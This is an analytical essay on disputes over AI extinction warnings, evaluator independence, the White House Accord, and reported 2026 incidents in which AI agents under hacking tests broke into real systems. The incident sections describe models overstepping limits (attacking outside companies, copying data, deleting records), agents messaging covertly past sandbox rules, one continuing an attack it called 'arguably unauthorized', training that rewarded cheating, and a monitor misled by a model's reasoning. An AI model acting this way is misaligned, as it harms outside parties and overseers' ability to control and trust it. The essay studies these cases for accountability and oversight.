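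Others made much the same argument that autumn. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) named data centres and "AI war machines" as the neglected subjects. The journalist Paris Marx called talk of extinction "a very effective way to distract" in *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, an interview with Goodman (2026) two weeks after Gebru appeared on the same programme.

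The argument combines four claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| The warnings are false | What AI systems can do, and whether people could stop a dangerous one |
| The warnings are marketing | Who gives them, what those people gain or lose, and what companies say in private |
| They take attention from present harms | What people worry about, and where money, news coverage and legislators' time go |
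| They come from a shared ideology | What the people who warn believe, and where they got it |

### The TESCREAL label

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the claim about ideology in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper in the journal First Monday in 2024. Torres studies the history of ideas about human extinction and used to belong to one of the movements the paper criticizes. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they coined the acronym to save space, because the same people kept turning up in several movements and listing every affiliation had become unmanageable. The letters stand for:

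- Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which took shape in the early 1990s
- Singularitarianism, which expects an AI to improve itself repeatedly until it far surpasses people
- Cosmism, in its modern form a plan to spread through space and re-engineer the universe
- Rationalism, a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better
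- Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from eugenics and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "First-wave" eugenicists, starting with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, wanted to improve the human stock over generations by controlling who had children. A second wave hoped to do it within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology. Transhumanism links the two waves. Its best-known early advocate, the biologist Julian Huxley, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru told Truthdig's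 audience that she had expected the connection to eugenics to be subtle but found that it was direct. Her example was Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI and, by her account, wanted to build it to create "post-humans".

The paper also lists discriminatory remarks by prominent members of these movements and notes that they have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and IQ. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says such attitudes remain widespread in the AGI movement, and that companies use the language of safety "to evade accountability". According to Jaiswal, a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while selling unsafe products.

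The history is better supported than the conclusion drawn from it. Huxley's role is documented, and Goertzel's stated aims are good evidence of his own motives. But neither shows why thousands of engineers at OpenAI or Google want to build AGI, and a list of offensive remarks can't show how common the attitudes are. Gebru and Torres allow for some of this. According to Globaia, an online guide to the paper, many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views.

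The writer Ozy Brennan thinks Torres often forgets that qualification. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* credits the label with exposing assumptions that insiders rarely notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both expect AI to determine humanity's future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would puzzle a medieval peasant more than their quarrels would. But an effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Brennan mainly objects that the dispute is about facts, since someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

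The case for prioritizing extinction risk depends on longtermism only when the estimated probability is very small. Gebru recalled an acquaintance telling her, more than a decade ago, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighs everything else because so many people might live in the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to about eight expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive, so nobody could rank it above malaria without counting trillions of people who don't yet exist. A 5% chance amounts to 400 million. Anyone who believed that figure would have reason to act without being a longtermist. The TESCREAL paper is therefore a good answer to the acquaintance but a poor one to someone who thinks the probability is high.

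An idea's origins don't make it false either. Galton, who founded eugenics, also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which researchers on AI bias use every day without endorsing eugenics.

### Who gains from the warnings

In November 2026, Gebru told Duran (2026) in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* what she thought motivated the executives' warnings. She pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic's expected share listings and to the defence contracts they want. In her view, the warnings contain a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

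A warning could plausibly help a company in this way. An investor who hears that a product might end the world may infer that it is enormously powerful, and a defence ministry may decide to buy it before an enemy does. But the timing of the warnings is weak evidence of the companies' motive, because Gebru said both that the companies had been amplifying the rhetoric before their stock market listings and that they were now using it as an excuse not to list.

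Her own recollections also suggest that Musk's fear of AI came before the product, though he may since have found a commercial use for the fear. She told Duran that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change, he replied that only AI could kill every human. OpenAI was founded that December, seven years before ChatGPT. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that many people in the field laughed at such talk then.

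Companies with dangerous products have more often played the danger down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives tobacco and energy as examples, and adds that frightening the public is a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. Risto Uuk works for FLI, so he has a stake in the dispute too.

The claim that extinction warnings are marketing is hardest to apply to people whose warnings go against the companies' interests. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for helping develop modern AI, published an essay in October 2026 urging staff who prioritize safety to leave the leading companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting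 responsibly. Alex Turner says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, the harm Gebru told WIRED people were avoiding, but he still ranks extinction as the greater danger.

None of this makes them right, and people can gain things other than money. Bengio runs a nonprofit that works on safer AI and presumably finds donors more easily when people are worried. But profit from selling chatbots doesn't explain what these three did.

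Gebru attributes warnings from people who don't profit from AI to ideology. When Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023 and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, she tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", according to People of Color in Tech (2023). Bengio may well have taken ideas from Bostrom. But if profit explains the warnings of everyone who profits and ideology explains the rest, no warning could ever count as an honest judgement of the evidence. A fair test would require saying in advance what an untainted warning looks like.

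The evidence from staff who remain at the companies is mixed. In July 2026, employees of rival laboratories jointly asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. They were especially concerned about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that agreement across such bitter rivalries was striking. But the statement didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, so a sceptic can fairly say that their employers gave up nothing.

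A speaker's interests affect how strong a statement is as evidence, but they don't make it false. The strength of a warning depends on how much more likely the person would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that extinction has a 5% chance, or odds of 5 to 95. If an executive would give the same warning either way, the listener learns nothing from it and should stay at 5%. If a researcher is three times as likely to resign in protest when the danger is real, a resignation raises the odds to 15 to 95, or about 14%. The factor of three is invented, and it should be smaller for someone with poor judgement, however sincere.

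If Gebru's argument succeeds, it is a reason to disregard the executives' testimony about extinction risk, but not to estimate the risk as lower than other evidence suggests. The same rule applies to her own work. DAIR's donors care about present harms and she has a book to sell, but her audit of face-analysis software was still accurate.

### Whether people stop caring about present harms

The claim about attention is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the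 samples for sex and political leaning.

Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

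The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
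|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for chance alone to produce three or four apparent effects at the usual threshold. The fall of 0.42 fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05) and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

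These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the short term, but much weaker evidence about the effect of hearing such warnings for years. The ratings also don't require trade-offs. A participant can give both dangers ten out of ten, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open whether warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

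News coverage gives some idea of how attention is divided among AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed reports from 27 countries and found that existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, effects on people's thinking, and unsafe content. Environmental risks came last. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with research papers and also found that journalists put more emphasis on tangible effects on society. Extinction was therefore not crowding out most present harms in the news, although data centres' use of power and water, one of Gebru's main concerns, got even less coverage. Both studies came out before the burst of publicity in September 2026, and a ranking can't show what journalists would have covered if they had written less about extinction.

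Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that extinction warnings distract politicians from present harms. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. That example is weaker now because Newsom signed a narrower law on the largest models in 2025. They also found no evidence that extinction warnings caused the boom in AI investment, and ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. They concede that the warnings could cause some distraction, because a programme to prevent one kind of harm may do nothing about another.

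The more persuasive version of Gebru's argument is about institutions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of extreme futures redirects resources and justifies leaving control of AGI to a few people, though it theorizes about how this happens without measuring it. AI companies' safety frameworks set out when a company must act, usually once a model could help cause a catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the TESCREAL paper, makes the more specific argument that harm to a particular group, such as black people, never triggers these frameworks because it doesn't count as existential.

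A framework of that kind would have done nothing about the error rates Gebru and Buolamwini found in 2018. Companies could correct this by adding other triggers to the existing ones. There is some reason for the frameworks to concentrate on models that escape their developers' control, because few laws deal with that risk, while discrimination is already illegal in many settings. Records of grants, hiring and officials' working time would show whether concern about extinction has displaced other work.

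### Autonomous weapons and Piper's reply

AI weapons are harder for Gebru's critics to dismiss than biased software, because the harm is death. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens by noting that armies already use AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight while others debate whether AI might one day kill everybody. Gebru is also right that the companies' actions conflict with their statements, since an executive who believes AI could destroy humanity needs a very good reason to seek military contracts.

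The example is awkward as evidence of distraction, though, because some of those who feared extinction also opposed autonomous weapons. FLI, which published the pause letter, also published an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Musk signed the 2015 letter, and Turner gave up a job over such weapons.

Responding to the WIRED interview, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that AI capable of improving itself would make the present harms worse too. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, armies would get more capable weapons sooner, police would get cheaper surveillance, and employers could replace workers faster. Courts and legislatures would have less time to respond to each change. So even someone who cares only about autonomous weapons would have a reason to worry about self-improving AI.

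Piper also complained that critics' examples of present harm keep shifting. That seems unfair to Gebru on this subject, since she was discussing technology companies' part in Israel's military campaign in Gaza in January 2024, on a podcast listed by The Nation (2024).

Present harms may also increase the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other threats to humanity's survival worse. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts would probably handle a pandemic badly. Both arguments show that people on either side have a shared interest in controlling AI, but not that the same measures would serve both. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, for instance, doesn't help a delivery driver whose employer monitors every stop.

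### Whether the danger is real

The warnings could still be wrong even if they are sincere and do not harm other causes. Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI might cause extinction, one of which is misuse. In 2022 researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. A similar method might be used to design germs.

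The other is loss of control, which people usually explain in steps:

1. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, so a powerful system may pursue something slightly different. King Midas got what he asked for and couldn't eat.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and gains more resources, so the system may resist being switched off.
3. An AI that is good at AI research could improve itself quickly and overtake people.
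4. By the time people notice the mistake, the system may be able to stop them from correcting it.

No step requires the system to hate anyone or to understand language in Bender and Koller's sense. The third step looks far less speculative than it did in 2023, now that AI systems have refuted a central conjecture in computer science. The two models' failure in Epoch AI's test showed that it still isn't settled, but the employees who wrote to Washington were describing something they thought they might see at work. In an older survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median estimate was a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction if AI reaches human level. That figure is only a summary of opinion, though not all of the researchers were selling AI.

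Gebru's answer is partly about the burden of proof. She told Duran that when she tells reporters "magical machine gods don't exist" and they ask how she knows, she replies that she isn't the person they should be asking. It is fair to put that burden on anyone who says superintelligence is certain, but her answer is less useful to governments, which often act on unproven dangers. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, and asks why they can't care about both kinds of risk. Without some minimum probability, Price's rule could justify almost anything, and Brennan says most longtermist philosophers regard that as a problem to solve.

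The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is not Gebru's co-author, considers extinction "very unlikely and speculative". She doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as not killing everyone. Her argument may confuse knowing what people value with caring about it, since a skilled fraudster knows what the victim values without caring about it. Other sceptics say the real danger is careless or malicious people, and that restraining them would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody can tell which kinds of carelessness matter most without studying the disaster scenarios that these sceptics want to set aside.

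The best argument against the risk, in my reading of the dispute's logic, is about the chances to intervene.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues add that an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until the whole economy ran without people, so there would be many points at which people could stop. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money, manipulate people and get round such obstacles. But they define a superintelligence as greatly exceeding people at nearly everything, so their reply is close to true by definition. The obstacles should work better against earlier systems, which may be excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

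They work only if people notice the problem and are willing to act. Nobody can calculate how likely they are to fail, but the chance doesn't seem low enough to ignore, particularly now that models from several companies have broken into real outside systems during security tests.

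## Break-ins during AI security tests, and who should investigate them

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. A tester usually gives the model a fictional target and a secret to retrieve from it. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should keep the model from reaching real systems. In 2026, four companies acknowledged that models under test had reached real systems anyway.

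### The incidents

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July the company disclosed that AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test.

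The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents that got stuck found a way to leave one another messages, which the sandbox should have prevented, and then looked for help outside the sandbox. About 1,200 agents joined in the messaging and about 700 in the attack, according to METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also used accounts on four other services and got administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. None of this improved their scores. Most already had the right answers but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had got them.

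OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the case a "warning shot". It concluded that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Anthropic searched its own records and reported three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth, from January, was discovered in August while staff were collecting records for METR, and the company disclosed it on 9 September. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

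| Model | What it did | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | It disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but did not check whether it had permission |
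| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | It misread the evidence at first, but stopped when it recognised that the systems were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | A preliminary look suggests nothing worse than the other three |

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In this case the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes the Meta case. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes the Google case, which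 affected three companies.

### Careless testers or reckless models

Gebru finds the Hugging Face case much less mysterious than OpenAI does. She told The Paper, in an interview republished by Eastmoney, that OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit security holes, tested them, and saw them do what they had been trained to do. She said proper isolation would have kept the models off the internet. She called the story of a super-powerful AI out of control absurd, and said it distracted people from asking why the testers had not secured the environment.

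OpenAI's own account supports her on security practice. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how serious the problem was. They closed the holes they knew about and let testing resume, and agents were back online by 8 July. No alert led OpenAI to the wider problem until 19 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Failing to get a warning to the right person is an ordinary management failure, whether the intruders are human or AI.

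Her statement that the models did as they were trained is true in one sense. OpenAI found that its research model had increasingly probed its surroundings for ways to cheat during training, and that the training had reinforced this. But nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and some agents acknowledged this. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then justified continuing because it would reach the solution. AI researchers use the term misalignment for a gap between what developers want and what a model does, and it is the first step in the usual argument that people could lose control of AI. Gebru cites the training as a reason not to worry about rogue AI, but people who do worry about it would explain the attack in much the same way.

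Anthropic's first explanation was similar to hers. In July it described its cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote. It now judged that the models had shown "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

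Two experiments on Mythos 5 led to the change. In the first, researchers edited the evidence in front of the model and restarted it at various points in the incident. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of the model that had not been working on the task. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The clues could therefore be understood, and being told that it was in a simulation does not fully explain what the model did.

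Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. The transcript is good evidence about the model's behaviour, though it comes from the company that made the model. Anthropic did not find a single cause of that behaviour in the training, and its attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak results.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been offline as intended. Each break-in needed both an open connection and a model willing to use it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. At those rates, if a company accidentally left ten such tests online, Mythos 5 would cause about eight incidents and a newer model about three.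 If it left only one online, even Mythos 5 would cause fewer than one on average. The numbers of tests left online are hypothetical, and Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world. Still, Gebru has good reason to ask about the network first, since isolating tests is a more familiar engineering problem than making a model cautious.

However, isolation can't protect people once a model is in use. Customers connect agents to email, websites and company databases because agents are of little use otherwise. The British test had an internet connection by design. In such settings, safety depends on the model's behaviour and on whatever monitors it. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, but that another kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's written reasoning led that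 monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

Neither explanation excuses the companies. If the isolation failed, whoever built or approved the test was careless. In Anthropic's cases an outside partner built the tests, which might matter in a dispute over who pays. If the model behaved recklessly, its developer had trained it to behave that way, even if unintentionally, and then ran it without the usual safeguards. A company that trained a reckless model and also failed to isolate it is at fault for both.

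Gebru fears that companies will still use their models' behaviour as a defence. She asked what would happen if a chatbot said something dangerous to a child and its maker replied that the chatbot, not the company, had said it. OpenAI and Anthropic have not argued this about the break-ins, and Anthropic has written that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". But the choice of explanation affects what people demand next. If they blame bad isolation, they demand security inspections and perhaps damages, whereas if they blame reckless models, they demand more research on training and a slowdown across the industry. Anthropic drew the second conclusion from its own incidents.

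### How independent METR is

OpenAI divided the outside work on the Hugging Face case. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped it check what had happened on the networks, while METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studied why the models had behaved as they did. So experienced security professionals took part, as Gebru says they should, but as advisers to OpenAI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had a narrow scope. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, concentrating on the week from 7 to 13 July. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". The terms excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, OpenAI's handling of the affair and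 its planned remedies. The investigation also mostly left out why the testers had not secured the environment, which Gebru thinks is the most important question. She told The Paper that METR's work was not a real audit, and given these limits, she was right.

She objects to METR itself because of its funding and friendships. She said that effective altruists fund it, and named Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. METR's listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, as well as donors with no obvious stake in Anthropic, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones.

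The companies do give METR free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR had raised in the six months to August 2026. A donation from an investor in Anthropic could still create a conflict of interest when METR assesses Anthropic. In the Hugging Face case, though, METR was assessing Anthropic's main rival, so such an investor would have had little reason to want it to be lenient.

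METR relies on the companies much more for access. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, the investigators wrote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledged that this affected their decisions while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it is also stronger evidence for Gebru's case than her remarks about donors.

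METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges points out that accountants face a stricter rule, since someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

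The problem extends beyond METR. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses people who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes an evaluator whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI. The problem arises partly because few people have the necessary skills. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must compete with AI companies for staff.

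These ties could bias evaluators without making them lenient. Someone who already fears losing control of AI may be quick to see misalignment where a network engineer would see a bad configuration. That would make a report more alarming, but could also draw attention away from a company's poor security. For Gebru's argument, bias in which questions evaluators ask is therefore more worrying than leniency. Almost all of METR's questions about the Hugging Face case were about the agents.

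Her remedy would only partly correct this. Security professionals are the right people to establish how a sandbox failed and who ignored the warning, but they don't usually know how to rerun a model from the middle of a task to find out whether it would have stopped. METR has some ability in both fields. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Later, they and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses. METR also had two security incidents that year, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

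### Evaluators inside the company

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. He wanted every leading developer to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Earlier evaluators often had only a few weeks with a model almost ready for release.

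Anthropic announced one such partnership within a week, with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In October, Anthropic gave similar access to METR. Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

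Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that have expertise, hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Neither of Anthropic's partners, Accenture and METR, fits perfectly. Anthropic pays Accenture, though Accenture is large enough to survive without the money. METR receives no money from Anthropic but can't do this work unless Anthropic gives it access.

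*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and removed nothing. The terms have since improved. Anthropic can remove confidential information, but METR may tell readers that it has done so and whether the findings depended on that information.

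METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible reason and one that anyone worried about an AI race would welcome. But readers have to take METR's word for much of what it saw, whereas a sceptic could rebuild the photograph collection that Buolamwini and Gebru used in 2018 and repeat their test. METR's friendships and its need for access therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

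### Evaluation, audit and the power to stop

An evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do. An audit determines whether a company's conduct or claims meet a standard set in advance. The 2018 test of face-analysis software was an "algorithmic audit" as researchers usually use the term, but here it would count as an evaluation because no standard set a maximum acceptable error rate.

In the Hugging Face case, an evaluator would ask how often the model attacks outsiders when it gets the chance. An auditor would start from OpenAI's rules on isolating tests, then ask who had checked the network, what staff did with the warning in May, and whether the records prove it. METR answered the evaluator's kind of question. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the terms of its work.

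Some evaluators want their work to be more like auditing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, as auditors do in other high-risk industries. This would make it harder for a company to deflect questions about its security by talking about its model. But a company that writes its own claims can leave out the awkward ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

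Amodei compared his plan to banking, where government examiners sometimes work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank regulation, thinks the comparison fails. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, quotes her as saying that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close it. An embedded evaluator can only investigate and report. If the company also chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their advice, Hill said, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

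Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for several developers, confirmed that evaluators have no veto but said they can force a company to make an informed decision before release. He had not seen the combination of stealth and unprecedented ability that people fear. But he thought external tests are not enough to judge a whole system, since an investigator may need the system's instructions, permissions, security controls and logs. His views support Amodei's argument about access and Gebru's argument about who should have it.

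Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. Hill noted that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks, and that large firms can afford constant supervision more easily than small ones. These problems are typical of regulatory capture, and a government inspector based at Anthropic would face the same temptations as METR's staff.

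Investigating a serious break-in requires both security professionals and people who can run experiments on models, and the company under investigation should not choose them or set their terms. METR has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four of its own cases for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. This is much broader than what OpenAI allowed, but Anthropic was still free to refuse the contract. The audits promised in the White House Accord and required by some state laws will be a real advance only if companies cannot refuse them.

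## The White House Accord and the claim that executives avoid oversight

No law obliges the signatories of the White House Accord to keep their promises. President Trump posted the one-page text, with a second page of signatures, on his social network Truth Social (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Six executives signed it with him: Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models but did not sign.

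Most of the wording is in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control over its frontier models, meaning its most capable ones:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
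2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside "auditor or evaluator" that checks the same thing independently.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer responds directly to the summer's break-ins. But the Accord sets no measurable standard for any of the four layers, and none of them entitles the public to read the auditors' findings. Because the third layer says "or", a company could satisfy it with a study like METR's of the Hugging Face case, which measured how the models behaved without checking the company's conduct. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

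On 3 December the six companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company must do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
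| Put minimum standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, which is odd because auditors check conduct against a standard. The companies will then write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges are still voluntary.

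A voluntary promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has long treated broken public promises, such as ignored privacy policies, as deception. A company that announced an audit and never held one might face that charge. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce, because almost any controls could be called robust.

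### Two ways to gain from regulation

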